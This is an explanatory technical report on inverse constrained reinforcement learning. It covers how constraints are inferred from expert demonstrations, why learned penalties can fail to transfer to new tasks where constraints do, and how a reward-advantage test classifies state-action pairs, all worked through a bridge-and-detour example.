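# Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning: Inferring Constraints from Expert Demonstrations

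## The problem: an expert passes up reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers constraints from an expert's behaviour. Its methods take the expert's goal as known, compare what the expert does with what would best serve that goal, and use the difference to infer which rules or limits the expert was following. The expert may be a human driver, a pedestrian walking round an obstacle or a trained robot controller. The limits may come from law, physics or a danger that the expert knows about and the observer does not.

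The running example in this report is a traveller who can take three routes to the same destination. The bridge is the quickest and brings a total reward of 10, the detour brings 9, and a track through a marsh brings 4. An observer who knows these rewards watches the traveller make the trip many times, and the traveller always takes the detour. An expert who cared only about reward would cross the bridge, but this traveller gives up one point on each trip. If the traveller is a competent expert, something must rule the bridge out. Avoiding the marsh needs no such explanation, since that route has the lowest reward.

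The figures 10 and 9 follow a shortest-path example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). An earlier bridge example appears in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), in a cartoon where an agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal. The fastest route crosses a lower bridge, but in the real world a lion occupies that bridge, and the expert, who knows this, takes the upper one. The agent trains on the reward alone, in a simulator with no lion, so it learns to use the lower bridge, and the lion eats it on its first real trip. If the agent had noticed the expert taking a needlessly long route, it could have concluded that it should avoid the lower bridge, without learning why.

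### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

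A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, which is simply the record of one run. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The only decision that matters at the fork is which of three actions to take, and the totals 10, 9 and 4 are already the values of the three routes.

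A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things to this. The first is a cost function $c(s,a)$, zero or positive, which says how much each action in each state counts against a limit. The second is the limit itself, the budget $\varepsilon$. Writing $J_c(\pi)$ for the discounted cost that a policy runs up on average, the forward problem of constrained reinforcement learning is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

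Suppose crossing the bridge has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0, the agent may never cross, so its best policy is to take the detour, for a reward of 9. With a budget of 0.25, it may cross on up to a quarter of its trips, and its best policy is to cross on exactly a quarter, for an average reward of 9.25.

The budget therefore determines whether a constraint is hard or soft. A constraint is hard if its budget is zero, so that no trajectory may incur any cost, and soft if its budget is positive, which limits cost only on average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every run (in CMDP terms, energy beyond the third unit has a cost and the budget is zero). As a soft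 constraint, it allows a run that uses five units if other runs use few enough to bring the average down to three.

Whether a hard constraint is appropriate depends largely on how predictable the environment is. Anwar and colleagues kept to hard constraints, on the grounds that safety rules and physical laws are often of that kind. Hard constraints also simplify the mathematics, because it only matters which state-action pairs (one action taken in one state) have a cost above zero, not how large the cost is. The cost function therefore reduces to a list of forbidden pairs. Gaurav and colleagues object that where actions have random outcomes, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. A car on ice may slide over the line whatever its driver does, so a rule with a budget of zero would leave no permitted way to drive.

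A hard constraint is the natural explanation for the traveller who never crosses the bridge. A soft constraint could produce the same behaviour only if the detour used up the whole budget. Otherwise, an expert seeking reward would use the remaining budget to cross occasionally.

### Running the problem backwards

In the forward problem the designer supplies the cost function and an algorithm finds the policy. ICRL reverses this. The observer has the environment (or a simulator of it), the reward function, a budget, and a set of demonstrations, that is, trajectories that an expert with policy $\pi_E$ has produced. The task is to find a cost function $c$ under which the expert's policy is optimal:

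$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon} J_r(\pi).$$

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible when it meets this condition, which requires that the expert stay within the budget and that every policy earning more than the expert exceed it. At the fork, with a budget of zero, a cost function that is zero everywhere fails the second requirement, because the bridge would be allowed and would earn more. A cost on the detour fails the first. A cost on the bridge alone meets both, but so does a cost on the bridge and the marsh together, and the condition by itself gives no reason to prefer either.

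For soft constraints, fixing the budget in advance is mostly a choice of scale. Doubling every cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged, so, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, an algorithm can hold the budget at any convenient value and adjust the cost function to fit. A harder problem is that the definition is stated in terms of the expert's policy, whereas a real observer has only a finite set of trajectories and must estimate the policy from them.

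The nominal reward is the reward that the observer takes as known. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two places it can come from. It may be a generic reward, such as "minimise time to the goal" or "minimise energy use", paired with a deliberately broad model of the environment. Their example is a model of cars in general, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road will never exceed 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Both limits count as constraints, and the observer can't tell from the trajectories which is legal and which is mechanical. Alternatively, the observer may learn the nominal reward from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking across an empty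 space, then used later walks to detect an obstacle that had since appeared.

ICRL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes there are no constraints and looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Scobee and Sastry trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked which objective a given control law optimises, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 restated the question for MDPs. The main difficulty is that more than one reward function always fits the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. In the fork example, an IRL algorithm could infer that the traveller likes the detour, dislikes the bridge, or both.

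ICRL removes part of this freedom by assuming that the reward is known. Gaurav and colleagues write that when reward and constraint are both unknown, it is hard to say whether a demonstrated behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both, so they fix the reward and learn only the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, a 2025 robotics paper, still distinguishes the two problems in this way. The inference depends on the assumed reward, which may be wrong. If the traveller takes the detour only for the view, an ICRL algorithm will infer a constraint on the bridge even though none exists.

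### Why not write the rule down?

A designer who can state a task's reward may still need to infer its constraints, because, as Anwar and colleagues argue, the two are not equally easy to state. Most tasks, they say, have the form "do this while not doing that", and the first half is often simple. Someone building a self-driving car can reward it for a short journey. The same instruction would be adequate for a human chauffeur, who already takes for granted many unspoken rules about traffic law and the safety of passers-by, but a reinforcement learning agent assumes none of them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, add that listing by hand every constraint a robot should respect across all its tasks is impractical.

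Even a single constraint can be hard to write down. One example, from the survey by Liu and colleagues, is the distance a driver keeps from other cars while merging onto a highway. Cars can safely drive closer together when the weather is good, speeds are low and the road is congested, but they need a larger gap when the weather is bad and traffic is fast and sparse. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) also mentions social norms as an influence on the gap. Few drivers could state the function they use to choose this distance, but they all demonstrate it when they drive.

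Gaurav and colleagues tried to recover such a function from real traffic. They built a driving environment from about 100 trajectories in HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and learned a constraint on the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, measured centre to centre. Their method and two rival ones all recovered the rule that faster cars need more room. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), all three put the required gap at roughly 60 to 80 metres, or 3 to 4 seconds of travel. Near 40 metres per second, their method gave 125 to 150 metres, while the rivals gave 160 to 180.

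The disagreement at high speed is harder to judge because nobody knows what constraint these drivers were obeying, so the error can't be measured. Gaurav and colleagues could only argue that their constraint was more plausible, since fewer of the situations that drivers had actually been in violated it. This is a general problem for the field, and it explains why so many of its experiments take place in simulation. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues wrote the constraints themselves, trained artificial experts to obey them, and then checked whether an algorithm could recover the constraints from the experts' behaviour alone.

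Chou and colleagues stress another motive for inferring constraints. A self-driving car must avoid collisions outright, but a learned reward can only penalize them, and a prohibition shared by many tasks may transfer to a new task better than a penalty does.

### From optimal control to ICRL

The central inference predates the name "inverse constrained reinforcement learning". Chou and colleagues came to it from optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best trajectory for a system whose equations of motion are known. (In optimal control, "cost" means the quantity that the expert minimises, such as path length. It is equivalent to the reward here with the sign reversed, and is unrelated to the cost function of a CMDP.) They observed that each safe and optimal demonstration implies a set of unsafe trajectories, namely all those that would have completed the task at a lower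 cost. If a shorter path respects the equations of motion, the limits of the controls and the required start and finish, but the expert did not take it, it must violate an unknown constraint.

Their algorithm samples many such shorter paths and divides the space into cells. It then searches for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell a demonstration passes through is safe and every shorter path passes through at least one unsafe cell.

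A toy experiment in the same paper measures how much the paths an expert did not take help identify the constraint. On a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are $2^{25}$, or about 33 million, possible forbidden regions. Using four demonstrations only to show that the cells they cross are safe leaves 256 of these. Also using the shorter, higher-reward paths that the expert did not take cuts the number to 3.

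Scobee and Sastry moved the problem into reinforcement learning. The earlier method could narrow down the possible constraints but offered no principled way to rank those that were left, so they preferred the constraint that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. Their approach worked only where the states could be listed one by one and the transition rule was known. Anwar and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2021 by training a neural network to classify which state-action pairs are permitted, and they named the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Some researchers, including Gaurav and colleagues, call the same task "inverse constraint learning".

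Most of the algorithms date from between 2020 and 2024, but both lines of work continue. On the control side, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses the start and goal points for the expert's next demonstration, instead of relying on whatever demonstrations are available. It picks the points expected to reduce uncertainty about the constraint the most. On the learning side, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer a common set of constraints from experts who pursue different objectives, and also estimate each expert's preferences. Nearly all the earlier methods assume that the demonstrations come from one expert or from several who want the same thing.

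## A constraint is not a negative reward

An observer who sees the traveller refuse the bridge could explain the refusal with a penalty in the bridge's reward instead of a constraint. ICRL would then become ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with no cost function or budget. Standard optimisation theory explains why such a penalty can replace the constraint within a single task. The penalty can fail once the agent has to act under different rewards.

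### How a constraint becomes a penalty

The expert's problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ while keeping $J_c(\pi) \le \varepsilon$. The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost beyond the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \varepsilon\big).$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then sets the price so as to make $L$ as small as possible. Against a policy that exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without limit and push $L$ towards minus infinity. Against a policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget. In symbols, the constrained problem is the same as

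$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Now let the opponent move first, so that the price is already on the table when the agent picks a policy. Swapping a maximum and a minimum often changes the answer. In constrained reinforcement learning it does not, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. (With finitely many states and actions, the reason is that reward and cost are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.) So there is a best price $\lambda^*$, and at that price the expert's policy maximises

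$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda^* J_c(\pi) + \lambda^*\varepsilon \;=\; J_{r-\lambda^* c}(\pi) + \lambda^*\varepsilon.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so an expert who is optimal for the reward $r$ under a constraint is also optimal for the modified reward $r - \lambda^* c$ without the constraint. The constraint becomes a penalty of $\lambda^* c(s,a)$ on each state-action pair.

The fork shows what the price means. Let $p$ be the share of trips on which the traveller crosses the bridge, with the detour taking the rest, so that the average reward is $9 + p$ and the average cost is $p$. With a budget of 0.25,

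$$L = 9 + (1-\lambda)\,p + 0.25\,\lambda.$$

The agent always crosses if the penalty is below 1 and never crosses if it is above 1. If the penalty is exactly 1, $p$ drops out and $L$ equals 9.25, which is what the constrained traveller earned. The multiplier is therefore the reward that one more crossing would have added. If the budget is zero, the last term disappears and every penalty of 1 or more gives the correct value of 9. So a soft constraint whose budget the expert uses up corresponds to one exact penalty, while a hard constraint corresponds to any penalty that is large enough.

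### The same penalty in a different task

Suppose an observer chooses a penalty of 1.5 for crossing the bridge. The bridge is then worth 8.5 and the detour 9, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward always takes the detour, as the traveller does. The observer therefore cannot use demonstrations from this task to distinguish the penalty from a prohibition.

Then roadworks slow the detour and its reward falls to 8. The bridge, at 8.5, is now the better route, so the penalised agent crosses it. An agent that has learned a cost on the bridge and a budget of zero still rules the bridge out, and it takes the detour because 8 is better than the marsh's 4. If the traveller avoided the bridge because it can't bear the weight of a car, crossing is still unsafe, since roadworks on the detour don't strengthen the bridge.

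The example assumes that the traveller was obeying a rule. The bridge might instead charge a toll worth 1.5 points, which the observer left out of the nominal reward. In that case, crossing it during the roadworks is the right choice, and the agent with the prohibition makes a mistake by avoiding it.

A very large penalty can work as a hard constraint in a predictable environment, provided that no later task offers a larger reward for breaking it. With a penalty of 1,000 on the bridge, for example, ordinary roadworks will not make the agent cross. But the traveller's demonstrations give only a lower bound on the penalty, because any value above 1 reproduces them. A designer who picks 1,000 has already decided that the bridge is forbidden and is using the number to encode that decision.

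Even a very large penalty behaves differently from a prohibition when outcomes are random. Say a new shortcut normally avoids the bridge, but a diversion sends one trip in a thousand across it. The expected penalty is $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$, so the agent will use the shortcut whenever it gains more than one point. A budget of zero would rule out the shortcut whatever the gain. If the constraint is soft, the same penalty is too strict. A traveller with a budget of 0.25 may cross on a quarter of trips, but an agent with the large penalty never crosses, so it loses a quarter of a point per trip by avoiding crossings that the budget allows.

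### Where no penalty is enough

Soft constraints cause a deeper problem when an observer tries to explain a constrained expert's behavior by a reward alone. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about this problem.

A small example illustrates their first result. An agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The budget allows an average cost of 0.5 per choice, so the expert takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Without a constraint, this mixture is optimal only if both actions have the same reward, because otherwise always taking the action with the higher reward would be better. But if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including always taking the risky action, which incurs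 twice the permitted cost.

Lindner and colleagues use a slightly different case in their proof. Each of two actions has its own cost, and each cost has a limit of one half, so the only permitted policy is to choose each action with equal probability. They prove that in some CMDPs, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an unsafe optimal policy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a CMDP may not.

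This result applies to agents that maximize reward alone. Many practical algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random, which breaks ties. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that with this type of bonus, the constrained problem and the unconstrained problem with reward $r - \lambda^* c$ have the same, unique solution. Without the bonus, the expert's policy is only one of the solutions to the unconstrained problem, and others may break the constraint. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 1, so both actions have a modified reward of zero, and the entropy bonus makes the agent choose each of them half the time, as the expert does. An observer who imitates the expert in the same task can therefore reproduce the expert's policy from the modified reward by using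 an algorithm with an entropy bonus.

The other result is harder to avoid because it concerns a change of task. If the reward of the risky action rises to 2 while its cost and the budget stay the same, the expert still takes it half the time, since the budget allows no more. But the penalty that produces an even mixture rises from 1 to 2, so no single penalty works for both tasks. If an agent keeps the old penalty of 1 in the new task, the risky action is worth one point more than the safe one. Even with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.25, the agent takes the risky action about 98% of the time. Lindner and colleagues prove this with two tasks, one where both actions earn the same reward and one where their rewards differ. They conclude that, without further assumptions, a penalty that works for two tasks is not guaranteed to exist, even if the observer knows both rewards.

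In each version of the example, the cost function and the budget stay the same and only the multiplier changes. It changes because it measures what the expert would gain from a slightly larger budget, which depends on the reward. A penalty combines the multiplier with the cost function, so it depends on the old task's reward. This is less of a problem for hard constraints. At the fork, any penalty above 2 keeps the agent off the bridge both before and during the roadworks.

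Lindner and colleagues also tested penalties in random 10-by-10 gridworlds with 20 goal cells and a limit on how often the agent could visit ten cells. They applied inverse reinforcement learning in three ways. One of these, much like ICRL, was given the demonstrators' true rewards and learned only a shared penalty. Over 100 random runs, none of the three learned safe policies. They were safest on tasks similar to those in the demonstrations, but still violated the constraints many times.

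Results in a driving simulator were similar. The demonstrations showed cars turning left and right at an intersection, and the test was to drive straight on. Crashes also lowered the reward, and the agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them. But they neglected the limits that conflicted with reward, such as the speed limit and the distance to other vehicles, and broke them much more often once the task had changed. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Their method, which allows only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour, stayed safe. The gridworld limits were soft, with randomly drawn budgets, so the gridworld experiment tested penalties under the conditions where they should do worst.

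### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most of the special machinery of ICRL is unnecessary. Their target is the way a typical algorithm nests one problem inside another. It trains a learner policy, adjusts the multiplier until that policy respects the current constraint, and adjusts the cost function until the policy matches the expert. As a single formula, this is

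$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[\,J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\,\big].$$

The bracket compares the expert's penalised reward with the learner's. The learner is trained to close the gap, while the algorithm searches for a cost function that reopens it by penalising the learner more than the expert.

In this formula $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, then doubling $c$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, and the algorithm can learn the product directly. This removes one of the three nested problems and leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward as a fixed term. In the blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, Hugessen motivates this simplification by arguing that the extra constrained optimisation may make the inverse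 problem harder than learning a reward, even though knowing the reward should make it easier.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated bodies from the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues: an ant, a half cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints forbid the body from entering part of the horizontal axis. They mainly compared against the benchmark's version of the neural-network algorithm from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which does use a Lagrange multiplier. Each method trained for 5 million steps in each environment, with five random seeds. They measured the share of test episodes with at least one violation, and the "feasible reward", the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

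They summarised each measure by four statistics, including the mean and median. A basic version of their method had a significantly lower violation rate than the rival on three of the four. It also generally collected more feasible reward, though the difference was not always significant. An improved version was significantly better on all four reward statistics and on three of the four for violations. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from pulling the learned cost towards zero on the state-action pairs that the expert had used, instead of clipping it to a fixed range.

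Earlier work had suggested that the Lagrangian approach works better with bad demonstrations, so Hugessen and colleagues trained the half cheetah on data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories broke the constraint. Both methods kept violations near zero. Their own method collected more feasible reward in all three conditions, but the advantage was statistically significant only at 20%.

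The clearest practical gain is easier tuning. Hugessen and colleagues adjusted only the cost function's learning rate for each environment, choosing between two values, whereas the rival method depends on many settings specific to each environment. There is less evidence that training is steadier, because results varied widely between seeds, and in two of the five environments the confidence intervals of the new methods and the rival method overlapped on both measures. The new and rival methods also train their policies with different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could explain some of the difference in results. When the researchers rebuilt the rival method on the algorithm they had used for their own, it performed poorly under all six settings they tried. They write that they "cannot conclude that IRL is strictly better than ICRL in all cases".

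These results seem to conflict with those of Lindner and colleagues because the two groups tested different things. Hugessen and colleagues tested their agents on the tasks that had supplied the demonstrations, and a ban on one part of an axis is close to a hard constraint, for which any sufficiently large penalty works. For a new task, they recommend treating the learned function as a cost function, whose scale is arbitrary, and computing a new multiplier for the new reward rather than reusing the old penalty unchanged.

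This advice solves the problem at the fork. The observer learns a penalty of 1.5 on the bridge and treats it as a cost of 1.5 with a budget of zero, so the agent stays off the bridge however bad the detour becomes. The advice also works for the risky action. The learned penalty is 1 and the expert incurs it half the time, so the observer can set the budget to the average cost, 0.5. When the reward rises to 2, the multiplier also rises to 2, and the agent still takes the risky action half the time.

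This solution reintroduces the budget, so the designer must decide how much learned cost counts as a violation. A neural network seldom outputs a cost of exactly zero for everything that is permitted, and with a budget of zero, tiny positive costs along the detour would forbid it as well. Inverse reinforcement learning can simplify the search for the cost function, but a new task still requires the agent to solve a constrained problem.

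### Fewer samples, weaker transfer

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) compares the two approaches directly. It calls the penalty approach "inverse reward correction". This approach learns a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal for the reward $r + \Delta r$, then adds the same term to the reward of a new task.

Their comparison of sample needs favors reward correction. The learner can query any state-action pair and receives a possible next state and an expert action in reply. They bound the number of queries it needs to estimate the full set of explanations to a given accuracy. The bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for reward correction and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for ICRL, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The ratio between these rates is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000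 for 0.99. ICRL needs the extra queries to work out which untaken actions would have earned more than the expert's, because it uses this to decide where a cost belongs.

These ratios compare two upper bounds with different constants, so they show how the guarantees scale but do not predict how many samples a given problem needs. In the gridworld experiments, though, reward correction did converge faster on the original task.

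A reward correction that keeps an agent out of a forbidden cell can fail when the environment changes. Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid of two columns and five rows, where the goal at the far end gives a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.7 and one cell on the direct route is forbidden. One step before that cell, going straight on is worth 4.9 and going round is worth about 2.4. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell lowers the value of going straight on to 1.9, so the agent goes round. The researchers then double the goal's reward to 20 and make movement unreliable in four of the cells. With the same correction, going straight on is now worth 6.8 and going round about 4.0, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have been enough by itself, because going round would have been worth only 4.8 even with reliable movement.

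For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that any feasible cost function learned in the old task keeps the agent away from every state-action pair that violates the constraint in both tasks. The guarantee covers only safety, so a cost function that forbids far too much also satisfies it. It is weaker for soft constraints, because a positive budget lets the agent sometimes visit costly pairs, and a change in how the environment responds to actions can alter how much cost the agent accumulates there. Even so, a new reward does not offset a learned cost function the way it offsets a penalty.

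Experiments in four gridworlds compared reward corrections with learned cost functions. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original tasks and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. On the new tasks, policies trained with the reward corrections from the original tasks entered forbidden cells. Policies trained with the learned cost functions came to avoid those cells, and their rewards approached the expert's.

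A fifteenfold increase in reward is a severe test for a penalty that was only just large enough before. The gridworld experiments show that such a penalty can fail, but they give little evidence of how often one would fail under the milder changes an agent might ordinarily meet. They also used the correction at its old size, without the rescaling that Hugessen and colleagues recommend. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest learning the cost function by whichever method trains best and imposing it as a constraint in the new task. Even that may not protect an agent whose environment responds differently to its actions. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), the constraint that these methods recover depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations.

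### When the constraint is known and the reward is not

Constrained inverse reinforcement learning has a similar name but solves the opposite problem. The observer knows the constraint and wants to learn the reward. For example, someone who knows the traffic rules might watch a driver to learn what the driver values while obeying them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this problem. An observer who ignores the known constraint and runs an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can recover the modified reward from the Lagrangian, $r - \lambda^* c$, which explains the behaviour. They warn that this reward need not produce the right behaviour under different dynamics or constraints.

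Even an observer who accounts for the constraint may learn too little. Suppose the observer at the fork knows that the bridge is closed and watches the traveller to learn the rewards of the three routes. When the traveller takes the detour, the observer learns that it has a higher reward than the marsh, but learns nothing about the reward of the bridge. That reward could be 10 or 0, because the traveller would have stayed off the bridge in either case. If the bridge reopens, the observer cannot reliably use the learned rewards to decide whether to cross.

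Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints only if it equals the expert's true reward plus a constant. Demonstrations from one environment rarely determine the reward that precisely. Even without constraints, many different rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in that environment under the standard method, which uses an entropy bonus, and a known constraint can add more.

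## Two reasons an expert stays away: forbidden, or not worth the trip

An observer who knows the rewards and wants to learn the constraint faces a similar gap in the evidence, because the traveller's avoidance of the bridge points to a prohibition and the avoidance of the marsh does not. Written out in steps, the inference about the bridge runs as follows:

1. The traveller's policy earns the most reward of all the policies that respect the constraint.
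2. Always crossing the bridge would earn more than the traveller's policy does (10 against 9).
3. Therefore, always crossing the bridge does not respect the constraint.

The conclusion follows logically from the premises. If crossing respected the constraint, a permitted policy would earn more reward than the traveller's, and premise 1 would be false.

The second premise fails for the marsh, because 4 is less than 9. A traveller would take the detour whether or not the marsh was forbidden. Both hypotheses predict the same trips, so even a thousand recordings of the detour make neither more likely.

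The argument depends heavily on Premise 1, which requires a competent expert and a correct nominal reward. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) learns constraints on sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation from demonstrations. It assumes that the experts are optimal in both reward and constraint satisfaction, but acknowledges that this may not hold. If a doctor kept to a low dose out of habit when a higher one would help the patient more, the argument would lead us to conclude wrongly that the higher dose was forbidden.

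### The reward-advantage test

Most tasks involve many decisions, so Yue and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the argument to one state-action pair at a time. The action value $Q^r(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that the expert would collect on average by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its usual policy from then on. The state value $V^r(s)$ is what the expert collects if it follows its usual policy from $s$ straight away. The reward advantage is the difference between them:

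$$A^r(s,a) = Q^r(s,a) - V^r(s).$$

None of these quantities involves the constraint, so an observer can compute them from the reward, the transition rule and the expert's policy. At the fork, $V^r$ is 9, so the detour has an advantage of 0, the bridge +1 and the marsh −5.

Suppose the expert reaches a state but avoids an action there that has a positive advantage. An agent that took this action in that state, and otherwise copied the expert, would get more reward than the expert and so must break the constraint. If the cost budget is zero and following the expert's policy afterwards incurs no cost, then the action itself must have a cost.

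Yue and colleagues prove that, when the budget is positive, an expert who avoids an action with a positive advantage must be using its whole budget. Suppose the budget is 0.25, the detour costs 0.05 and the bridge costs 1.05. A traveller who always took the detour would have 0.20 left over. Crossing the bridge on a fifth of trips would use up exactly this amount and raise the average reward from 9 to 9.2, so always taking the detour would not be optimal. The same argument works for any leftover budget if the share of crossings is small enough. An observer who never sees the traveller cross can therefore conclude that the detour uses up the budget and that the bridge costs more than the detour.

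### Three kinds of state-action pair

The test leads to a division of all state-action pairs into three kinds. It compares the cost of an action with the expert's own, using $Q^c(s,a)$ and $V^c(s)$, which are defined like the reward values but sum costs instead of rewards.

| Kind of pair | Does the expert use it? | Reward advantage | Condition on cost | At the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | Yes | Not part of the test | $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$ | Detour |
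| Constraint-violating | No | Positive | $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$ | Bridge |
| Non-critical | No | Zero or negative | $Q^c(s,a) \le V^c(s)$ | Marsh |

For a hard constraint, $V^c$ is zero, because the expert never incurs any cost. The conditions then reduce to a positive cost on the bridge and no cost on the detour or the marsh.

The evidence is also consistent with a cost on the marsh, since the expert would still be optimal. Yue and colleagues set the marsh's cost to zero because they want only the costs needed to explain the expert's behaviour. The table therefore describes a smaller set than the feasible cost set in the broad sense, which contains every feasible cost function.

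Yue and colleagues limit the division to hard constraints and to soft constraints with a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state. The rule for expert-consistent pairs can fail when the expert randomises. The traveller who crosses the bridge on a quarter of trips has an average cost of 0.25, but the bridge costs 1 and the detour 0, so neither action matches the average even though the expert uses both. Requiring a deterministic expert excludes many realistic cases, because an expert with a soft budget often has to randomise to use all of it.

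### A formula for the cost function

The three conditions can be combined into one equation, which Yue and colleagues write as

$$c = A^r\zeta + (E - \gamma P)V^c.$$

For a single state-action pair, this means

$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A^r(s,a) + V^c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

The factor $\zeta(s,a)$ (zeta) is zero or positive and sets the size of each pair's cost. The observer can choose it freely within limits, so the formula describes a set of cost functions. $E$ copies the value of a state to every action available there. The sum is the cost that the expert would incur on average from the next state onwards, and the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces it because it comes one step later.

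The conditions in the table require the cost of an action to exceed the expert's cost when the reward advantage is positive, to equal it for the expert's actions, and not to exceed it otherwise. Setting $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s) + \zeta(s,a)A^r(s,a)$ satisfies these conditions. $Q^c(s,a)$ is also the immediate cost $c(s,a)$ plus the discounted future cost, so subtracting this future cost gives the formula.

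With a hard constraint, all the $V^c$ terms vanish and $c = \zeta A^r$. The detour's cost is zero for any $\zeta$. The bridge's cost is $\zeta$, which can be any positive number. The marsh's cost would be $-5\zeta$, but costs cannot be negative, so $\zeta$ must be zero there.

Now suppose the constraint is soft, with a budget of 0.25, and the detour uses all of it. No cost remains after the trip, so the bridge has a cost of $0.25 + \zeta$ and the marsh has a cost of $0.25 - 5\zeta$, with a separate $\zeta$ for each. The marsh's cost can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.25.

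In the soft case, however, the formula admits some cost functions that do not explain the expert. The 2024 version of the paper presents the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but a bridge cost of 0.26 and a marsh cost of 0 satisfy them and still leave the detour suboptimal. A traveller could cross the bridge on about 96% of trips and use the marsh on the rest, for an average cost of 0.25, which is within the budget, and an average reward of about 9.77. If the marsh cost is 0, the bridge cost must be at least 0.30 for the detour to be optimal. The conditions compare one action at a time with the expert's, so they miss mixtures in which a low-cost, low-reward action offsets a high-cost, high-reward one. Hard constraints avoid this problem because lower costs elsewhere cannot offset a forbidden action.

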